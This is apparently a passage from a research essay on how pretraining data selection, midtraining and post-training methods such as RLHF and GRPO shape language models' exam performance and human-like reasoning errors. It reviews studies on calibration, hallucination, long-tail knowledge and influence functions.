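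According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the winning examples are instructions from a synthetic dataset and the Reddit answers that users voted highest. Neither source is especially authoritative, but in both, someone asks for something and gets a clear answer. Exam-style benchmarks have the same form, which may be part of the reason these examples work so well.

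Choosing text by some more obvious signs of reliability lowered the average score. In runs with 1 billion weights, keeping the pages that other sites link to most lowered the average from 27.5 to 26.1, while the best classifier raised it to 30.2. Replacing a third of the best-filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources lowered the average from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same sources had helped when the web text was poorly filtered.

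The gains do not seem to come from test questions left in the filtered text. When the researchers removed matches with MMLU from that text and trained a new model on it, the model scored 52.7%, compared with 51.8% before the removal.

*The FineWeb Datasets* describes a filter aimed more directly at teaching material. A Llama 3 model, instructed to focus on grade school and middle school, rated the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learned to imitate the ratings. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The researchers then trained models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. Training on the filtered text raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. The filtered text had a larger share of pages on education and history, but a smaller share on business,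 finance and law.

Later comparisons suggest that each filter improves some abilities more than others. *SmolLM2* (2025) trained models on equal amounts of the two filtered collections. Models trained on the educational one did better on MMLU and school science, while those trained on DataComp-LM's did better on two tests of common sense. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) introduced an educational filter that improved the overall average but hardly changed scores on MMLU and its variants. Reflection compared its own classifier with DataComp-LM's and estimated that training on data chosen by DataComp-LM's would take 35% more computing to reach the same loss, though this loss measures how well a model predicts web text, not exam answers.

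Stricter filtering is not always better. DataComp-LM's results improved as it reduced the share of pages it kept from 20% to 10%. In multilingual experiments, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% to 20%. Reflection found that the best share to keep grew with the size of the training run, probably because a longer run exhausts a small collection and has to repeat it.

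These comparisons show that the choice of text alone can raise exam scores by several points, which is much less than the gap between an average writer's score and GPT-4's. None of them used the LSAT, which depends much less on knowledge than MMLU does.

### Worked solutions at the end of pretraining

Developers save some of their best material for a short final stage, often called midtraining. A small source would have little effect among trillions of other tokens, but it can make up a large part of this stage. For Olmo 3, the stage used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. About a third was carefully filtered web pages and PDFs, a fifth was code, and another fifth was mathematics that language models had written or rewritten. The rest was questions with answers (14%), written-out reasoning (8%) and instructions (6%).

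The scores rose steeply:

| Benchmark group | 7 billion weights, before | After | 32 billion weights, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 69.7 |
| Code | 19.8 | 31.9 | 29.8 | 39.7 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.2 | 72.3 | 75.6 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 85.7 |

Part of this rise may come from changes other than the text. Developers also make smaller adjustments to the weights at the end of training, which usually improves a model by itself. The larger model's final score also comes from averaging the weights of two runs.

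Ettinger and colleagues therefore did many short training runs on half web text and half text from a new source, and compared them with runs on web text alone. Adding written-out reasoning about mathematics and programming raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 18.4 to 26.8, but lowered the MMLU score from 55.2 to 53.7. Adding Reddit discussions that a language model had turned into multiple-choice questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 and lowered the GSM8K score from 22.4 to 21.2.

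Training on worked mathematics solutions evidently does not give models a general ability to answer exam questions, at least at this size. A full-length test supports this. When the researchers replaced the practice questions and instructions with more mathematics, code and reasoning, the mathematics score rose from 57.3 to 60.8, but the score on multiple-choice questions outside science fell from 77.4 to 69.6. However, a mix with both instructions and written-out reasoning did better in every group of benchmarks than an equally long mix with neither. The mathematics score rose most, from 43.1 to 48.7.

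Some of the late material closely resembles the tests. Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 practice problems that come with a benchmark called MATH. A short training run in which the generated problems made up half of the text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. The researchers also found complete sets of benchmark questions in existing collections and removed them. A model can therefore get a lot of exam practice before post-training begins, and it may have learned from published LSAT explanations in a similar way.

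This final stage is also when developers most often check whether the text is correct. One Olmo 3 source, which made up just 0.16% of the stage, contains only problems whose answers a program can verify, and the researchers discarded reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Reflection did much more checking. Its first midtraining stage had 850 billion tokens, 90% of them new, and the company compared generated solutions with published answers, ran code against tests, and had language models review explanations. Some programming problems had neither tests nor a reference solution, so the company had several models solve them and reviewed the results. These checks should catch most scattered errors, but they are less likely to catch a mistake that the models share, since the reviewer may well make it too.

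A mix of training text that works well for one model does not always work as well for another. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the text that Olmo 3's developers had prepared for a further stage of training, in which a model learns to handle long documents. Using this text lowered the score on a long-document benchmark by 2 to 3 points, and most of the mixes compared produced about the same score.

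### Well-written mistakes

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pretraining text. In practice it means that a page resembles certain examples or that a language model rates it as educational. Neither test requires the page to be true. Such a filter would probably keep a polished newspaper story about how laptops filled the town library, but it might drop a misspelled forum post pointing out that the other library had closed.

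In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues applied the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favored articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

Reflection's tests suggest that a filter can raise exam scores without agreeing with people about quality. The company picked a small set of web pages that were clearly good or clearly bad but hard for a classifier to judge, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It then measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one. FineWeb's educational classifier did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 65% for DataComp-LM's and 91% for Reflection's own. Because Reflection chose difficult pages, these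 figures exaggerate how poorly the older filters do on ordinary text. Still, both older filters had clearly improved benchmark scores.

Filtering can still favor good reasoning if people who reason carefully also tend to write clearly. That seems likely for arithmetic or school science, but much less likely for the Linda problem, where educated people make the same mistake as everyone else and explain it in equally good prose.

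There is also some reason to keep bad text in the training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filters improved results on nearly all tasks, even though they removed at least 10% of the text. However, the models trained on text most heavily filtered for toxic language were the worst at recognizing such language, though they also produced the least of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion weights on different proportions of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic at first, but also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. This made the toxicity easier to suppress afterward, with less damage to the models' other abilities.

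The same could be true of fallacies, since a model that had read only sound arguments might be bad at finding the flaws in LSAT arguments. But the comparison may not hold, because toxic language is usually recognizable from the words, whereas a bad argument can look exactly like a good one.

Researchers could test this directly by varying the share of wrong solutions in an otherwise realistic training mix and examining how the model reasons about new questions. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Krestnikov paired right and wrong solutions, but in artificial mathematics. Researchers could do the test inexpensively with short training runs like those for Olmo 3, which used 5 to 10 billion tokens each. They could also compare the effects of scattered errors and a single shared error, keeping the writing style the same.

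Outsiders cannot examine the training mix of the models that started the debate. *OLMo* (2024) noted that developers often keep their pretraining data private even when they release a model's weights. *AboutMe* (2024) found that descriptions of filtering were sometimes missing or too vague to reproduce, and cited a 2023 publication by OpenAI. Reflection gives token counts for five broad categories, but says only that part of Beam's web text came from "third-party providers". Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often GPT-4 was trained on explanations of LSAT questions, or how many of the pages in its training data about people like Linda got the probabilities right.

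## How much of the ability comes from training after pretraining?

Only post-training can reward a model for being right, however carefully developers choose the pretraining text. If exam scores come mainly from post-training, good reasoning prevails over bad because developers have in effect graded the models' answers.

### How developers reward good answers

The simplest method is imitation. Developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them, using the same loss as in pretraining. The gain in correctness comes from which answers they choose. If only 15 of 100 texts solve the Linda problem correctly and developers keep just those 15, a model that matches frequencies gives the right answer every time. The model can also write the answers itself. In STaR, a method that Ku describes, a model writes out its reasoning on questions, and developers train it on the attempts that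 reached the right answer, then repeat the process.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Developers then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This favors correct answers only if the raters recognize them. With raters like Tversky and Kahneman's students, 65% of whom preferred the argument from resemblance about Linda to the valid one, the formula would give the bad argument a score 0.62 higher than the good one, and training would teach the model the fallacy.

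For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer against a known solution or run the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and gets two right. Each right attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with this average:

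| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus average | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right | 1 | +0.75 | More likely |
| Six wrong | 0 | −0.25 | Less likely |

GRPO then divides the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which here gives about +1.73 and −0.58. If Aᵢ is the result for attempt yᵢ at question x, the weights move in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would most increase the log probability of that attempt.

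The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the individual steps. If an attempt contains a mistake but reaches the right answer, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the mistake. Blind guessing on a five-choice question earns the reward a fifth of the time. But once the model is right more than a fifth of the time on average, training discourages guessing more than it reinforces it over many questions.

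The best model under this reward is very different from the best one under the pretraining loss. The expected reward on a question is the probability q of answering correctly, so it is highest at q = 1. In the invented example of 100 texts about Linda, the model that was right 99% of the time had by far the highest loss but would earn the most reward. Still, the pretraining text determines where the model starts. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

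### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of its exams. According to its technical report, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. An average can hide changes on individual exams, but post-training evidently explains very little of GPT-4's exam ability in 2023. That ability came from pretraining, so Dorst's question about how a predictor favors good examples over bad ones still needs an answer for GPT-4.

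Post-training had a much larger effect on popular misconceptions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, reports that on TruthfulQA's questions about them, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but did much better than it after RLHF. Human raters probably know that breaking a mirror does not bring bad luck, so they can reward the true answer even where the false one is common in the training text. They may be less helpful on a Linda problem, where many of them would make the same mistake as the model.

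OpenAI also found that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. Pretraining encourages good calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

A reward for correct answers does not. Suppose a model faces many two-choice questions that it can't tell apart, and the first choice is right on 70% of them. If it picks the first choice with probability q, its expected reward is

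0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model would then be certain every time and right 70% of the time. The reward has the same effect on the weights as a low temperature has on the answers. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for answers that people preferred, so this is only a possible explanation for its loss of calibration, but a similar argument applies if raters usually prefer one answer to the other.

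### Did post-training introduce the biases?

In the discussion under Dorst's post, the calibration finding raised the possibility that RLHF had introduced GPT-4's human-like errors, but Dorst gave three reasons for caution.

He argued that a system is well or badly calibrated only on a given set of questions, not in general. For any system that doesn't know everything, one can build a test from false statements in which it has more than 50% confidence, and it would get every answer wrong. A loss of calibration on one test therefore does not imply a loss on others.

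He also believed that RLHF had greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on the same test on which its calibration got worse. This seems to be a misreading, because the large improvement was on TruthfulQA, while OpenAI measured calibration on questions from MMLU. Finally, he said that OpenAI presumably released the post-trained version because it was more useful. If so, post-training could have made the conjunction fallacy more common by teaching GPT-4 to communicate helpfully, which would fit Dorst's view that the fallacy comes from trying to be informative.

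Dorst had no access to the base model, so none of this establishes where the errors came from. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied the question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using models they could train themselves. Earlier work by Itzhak had found that models trained to follow instructions often show stronger biases than their base versions, but the training could have either created those biases or brought out ones that were already there.

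To separate the effects of pretraining and later training, Itzhak and colleagues trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, producing 12 trained models. Then they measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to one that invites the bias. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent bias.

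If biases come from the instructions, models trained on the same instructions should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. The second grouping fit better:

| Models grouped by | Separation of the groups (silhouette score) | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instructions | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
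| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

A silhouette score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and one near 0 means overlapping groups, so 0.104 is low even though it is the best of the three. Models with different bases were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which other developers had trained on instructions, showed the same pattern.

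Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining and that later training adjusts how they appear. Their measurements of belief bias show that this adjustment can be large. On valid arguments, the original instruction training moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. On invalid arguments, it raised both scores from almost zero, T5's to 0.39 and OLMo's to 0.53. The biases were barely measurable before instruction training, perhaps because base models often fail to answer the question.

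The comparison is also limited because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, and T5 learned mainly by filling gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. The comparison covered only training by imitation, so the results do not apply directly to RLHF or to training that rewards checked answers. They do make it plausible that pretraining gave GPT-4 the tendency and post-training affected how strongly it showed, which would make both sides in the discussion partly right.

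### The LSAT with thinking switched off

The models that now lead on the LSAT have been through much more post-training of a kind that directly affects reasoning. According to Ku, developers train their chains of thought with reinforcement learning. Two of the models in Ku's study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, let users switch this thinking off, so Ku gave them the same questions with and without it:

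| Model and test | Thinking on | Thinking off | Right only with thinking | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, April 2025 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4, April 2025 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5, older tests | 98.8% | 95.5% | 38 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, older tests | 97.9% | 95.4% | 33 | 7 |

GPT-5's drop on the April test is small enough to be chance, but the larger set of older questions leaves little doubt that thinking helps both models. On the older tests, thinking raised Claude's score by 3.9 points in Logical Reasoning but only 0.2 in Reading Comprehension. GPT-5 gained 3.8 points in Logical Reasoning and 2.7 in Reading Comprehension.

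The 93.5% and 90.9% don't show what pretraining alone achieves, because GPT-5 with thinking off still has the weights that resulted from all its post-training. Practice at reasoning in writing may also have improved its immediate answers, in which case the five-point gap understates what post-training contributed. The gap could also overstate that contribution, since a model that has learned to rely on thinking may do unusually badly without it.

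Even with thinking turned off, the models could have worked through the question in their visible replies, because Ku's basic prompt asked for the answer but did not forbid an explanation. The test therefore measures the value of a separate thinking phase more than the value of reasoning in writing.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to give the LSAT to the base models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Ku did not run this test. Outsiders cannot run it on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, but they could for DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek has published the weights of its base model. Including a few solved questions in the prompt would help the base model recognize the task.

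### What reinforcement learning did for DeepSeek

DeepSeek's results show how much rewarding correct answers can matter. The company first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey, since updated) explains that this training used no imitation and rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the required format.

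*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. Guessing hardly helps on the AIME because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek developed the full R1 in stages that alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. At one point, the company had the model write many answers, kept the best, and trained it on about 800,000 examples, including some that did not involve reasoning. The last stage added rewards based on human preferences, so R1 combines all the main methods of post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, while the finished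 DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but much less training in long reasoning, scored 39.2%.

These gains are far larger than the 0.3 points that post-training added to GPT-4's exam average. But the tests are very different, and a base model may lose points for reasons other than bad mathematics. It may ramble, fail to address the question or put the answer where the grader does not look.

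### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning might have taught R1-Zero to solve problems that its base model couldn't, or it might have made correct solutions more common on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An invented set of ten problems shows why the choice of k matters:

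| | Chance of success per attempt | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% on every problem | 10% | 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% on five problems, 0% on the others | 45% | 50% |

Training makes this model more than four times as accurate but leaves half of the problems out of its reach.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its reinforcement-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

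With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in a school mathematics benchmark. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, training a smaller model to imitate a stronger one raised the share of solved problems at every number of attempts, so it seems to have taught the smaller model something new.

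The same measure would be useless on the LSAT, because someone who guesses at random among five choices has an 89% chance of getting a question right at least once in ten attempts. Researchers would have to judge the reasoning behind each answer.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) cites other evidence that the ability is already in the base model. Karan and Du matched the results of reinforcement learning without any further training, by sampling repeatedly from a base model and using its own probabilities to guide the choice among samples. This is similar to lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole solutions instead of single tokens.

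Bangera and Gupta studied a model with a billion weights across 13 stages of reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted mistakes in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every stage for one kind of mistake, with no clear trend. The researchers conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented errors. However, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little change to detect.

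Unlike Yue and colleagues, they found no loss of solvable problems. The share solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128.

### A reply to Yue and colleagues

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the number of solvable problems often falls, but argue that the fall can hide real gains. They start with the eight attempts from the example of a single update. If only one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. More training on this problem cannot improve that chance and can only concentrate the model's probability on fewer kinds of solution, which may harm its performance on other problems.

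Chen and colleagues tracked problems that a base model with 7 billion weights had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary reinforcement learning, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Most of these losses came late in training. On two benchmarks, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the practice problems raised accuracy on a single attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

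The researchers then trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO would learn nothing from these, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes the failed attempts less likely and others more likely. After this training, the model solved a larger share of problems within 256 attempts than the base model did on difficult benchmarks.

They developed this into a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. On the 2025 AIME, it raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the improvement is three problems. On the other three benchmarks, the method matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point.

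Failing 256 times also does not prove that a model can't solve a problem. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, all 256 will fail about 60% of the time. The base model might have solved some of the newly solvable problems with more attempts, and Chen and colleagues include an analysis of this sampling noise.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes each step of a solution more reliable, and that the model can then complete longer solutions that it couldn't before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and training raises the success rate on each from 50% to 90%. The chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%. Before training, the model would probably fail 256 attempts in a row. After training, it would succeed in about one attempt in three, although it has learned no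 new step.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a wholly new step. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining, but calls the evidence on completely new skills unsettled. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests the result depends on the problem. Where the base model already succeeds, training makes success more frequent, and near the limit of the model's ability, training may produce something new. This fits both sets of findings. It also explains why pretraining still matters so much, since reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts, or at least some successful steps, to build on.

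### Are the top scorers still word predictors?

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 produce text one token at a time, but they were not trained only to predict the next word. Neither was GPT-4, although its exam scores came almost entirely from that kind of training. For the models that score 98% on the LSAT, next-word prediction was only the first stage of training.

The description "next-word predictor" fits the two weakest models in Ku's study better than it fits the others. These small DeepSeek models learned by imitating R1, that is, by predicting the next token in selected text that R1 had written. Their size may well explain their low scores, so the scores are not evidence that imitation is a poor method. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, so the small models also benefited indirectly from rewards for correct answers.

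No published figure divides the top LSAT scores between pretraining and later training. The dispute over reinforcement learning suggests that the two contributions do not simply add up, because the reward can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. Pretraining has to produce some good reasoning about arguments before later training can make it the model's usual response.

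The reward helps more on some problems than on others. A program could check the answer to a Linda problem, so developers could train a model to get such problems right, including versions with new names and jobs. It is not publicly known whether they have done so for any of the leading models. GPT-5's low rate of conjunction fallacies in the election forecasts could come from such training, from better reasoning in general, or from its pretraining text.

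## What can a model's right and wrong answers tell us about its training data?

Very different training texts can produce the same exam score, depending on how a model turns the text into answers. Suppose a base model gets 80% of a set of five-choice questions right. Any of these three texts could be behind it:

| Right answers in the text | How the model answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
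| 80% | Matches frequencies, at a temperature of 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 36%, with 16% on each of four wrong choices | Matches frequencies, at a temperature of 0.29 | 0.36^3.42 / (0.36^3.42 + 4 × 0.16^3.42) | 80% |
| 60%, half from answer keys (90% right) and half from chat (30% right) | Puts five-sixths of its weight on answer keys | 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 | 80% |

In the second row, most of the answers in the text are wrong. We might not be able to tell the first two rows apart even if we knew the model's probabilities for every choice. If the wrong answers in the first text are spread evenly among the wrong choices, both models give each wrong choice a probability of 5%.

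Further tests could distinguish the three models. At a temperature of 1, the second model's score drops to 36%, while the others stay at 80%. The third model's score drops to 40% if the questions look like casual chat and it then puts only a sixth of its weight on answer keys. But these tests work best on a base model, because an outsider would not know how much post-training had sharpened the probabilities.

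### Wrong answers from text without errors

A wrong answer does not show that the training text contained anything false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads a model to make some false statements even if every statement in the training text is true.

Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from everyone else's. Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which are about people whose birthdays it states only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear exactly once to estimate how much a sample has missed. Here, it estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the text. For those people, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong,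 so it should get at least about 20% of the birthdays in further statements wrong.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of statements, s is the share that appear once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In the example, with δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts the text very badly, so its δ is large. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero and so makes this way out unlikely. Post-training can make a model say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for that answer. A confident wrong answer may therefore come from developers training models to do well on such tests.

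The birthday argument does not explain the Linda error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper, notes that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts, such as arithmetic. The conjunction rule, which the Linda error breaks, is also systematic.

Kalai and colleagues describe other causes of error that do not require false text. A model that sees only the last two words must give "her mind" the same probability after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", and likewise for "his mind". Across the two sentences, it will be wrong at least half the time, however good its training text. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly, so V3's errors probably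 come from processing words as tokens instead of letters.

Models can also go wrong on questions that differ from their training text. For example, a model that tends to choose what fits a description could make the Linda error even if nobody in its training text had ever misjudged a probability.

### How often the text states a fact

A model's accuracy on simple facts gives some indication of how many of its training documents cover them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large set of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about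 10,000.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To check, the researchers looked at how well people answered a second set of questions when given the background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, while the models did worst on them.

They also took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from the training text, and trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on what was left. It did much worse than a model trained on the full text on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that had had few, which the full-text model had mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that repetition in the text causes the higher accuracy.

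The relative counts were similar across five large text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. An outsider can therefore use a public collection to estimate how often a fact appears in a private one, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare facts persist in newer models, even though larger models do better on average.

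Counting documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer would not work for the Linda problem, because an article about Linda usually mentions both the right and the wrong answer, whichever one it endorses. By contrast, a document that mentions both Dante and Florence often says that Dante was born there. In one sample, about a third of such documents contained enough information to answer the relevant question.

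### Likely and unlikely wording

Models are also more likely to get an answer right when it is a likely sequence of words. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. Both tasks have a definite procedure, so the likelihood of the answer should make no difference.

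GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common online as ciphers that shift each letter by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but it decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the calculation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. GPT-4 could have made these errors without either wrong answer appearing in its training data.

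Training for reasoning reduces these effects without removing them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was much better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse alphabetical order. Newer reasoning models may be less sensitive to wording.

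A model's tendency to produce likely text may contribute to the Linda error. After a description of a student activist, a sentence that calls her a feminist is more likely to follow than one that mentions only her job at a bank. A model might therefore write the wrong answer even if it has learned the conjunction rule. Researchers could check this by having the model answer with a letter, so that the two answers are about equally likely as text. If the error persisted, the wording of the answer could not be the main cause.

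### Tracing an answer to documents

The exact way to measure how much a document contributed to an answer is to remove it, train the model again and compare. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence of document d on answer a = −∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L(d) is the loss on document d, and its gradient ∇L(d) determines the direction in which training on d moves the weights. ∇log p(a) is the direction of weight change that most increases the probability of answer a. The Hessian, H, describes how steeply the total training loss rises when the weights change in different directions. The influence is positive if training on d increases p(a).

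Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on each answer, then searched the 500 most influential ones for the answer itself:

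| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematics problems with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

(The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure.)

For 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found steps of the solution in documents outside the 500 most influential, so the answers were not simply missing from the documents. The influential documents more often showed a method. The top 100 included explanations of how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, for 16 of 20 slope problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

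These results support the idea that a model combines many examples into a general method, which it would need to answer a new LSAT question. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, and Ruis and colleagues concede that the models might depend on rare documents outside it, though they think this unlikely for such simple mathematics. They also left out post-training text and chose kinds of problems that the models usually solved. Identifying the most influential documents could also help explain an error on an altered Linda problem. The model probably learned the error from wrong answers to similar questions if those were the most influential documents, but if character sketches were, it probably applied a useful rule where it didn't apply.

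A faster approach is to search the training text for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to compare an OLMo model's answer with all 3.2 billion documents in the model's training data. In one example, the model solved a problem from the AIME, and the tool found one of the model's calculations, word for word, in the post-training data. The developers warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer.

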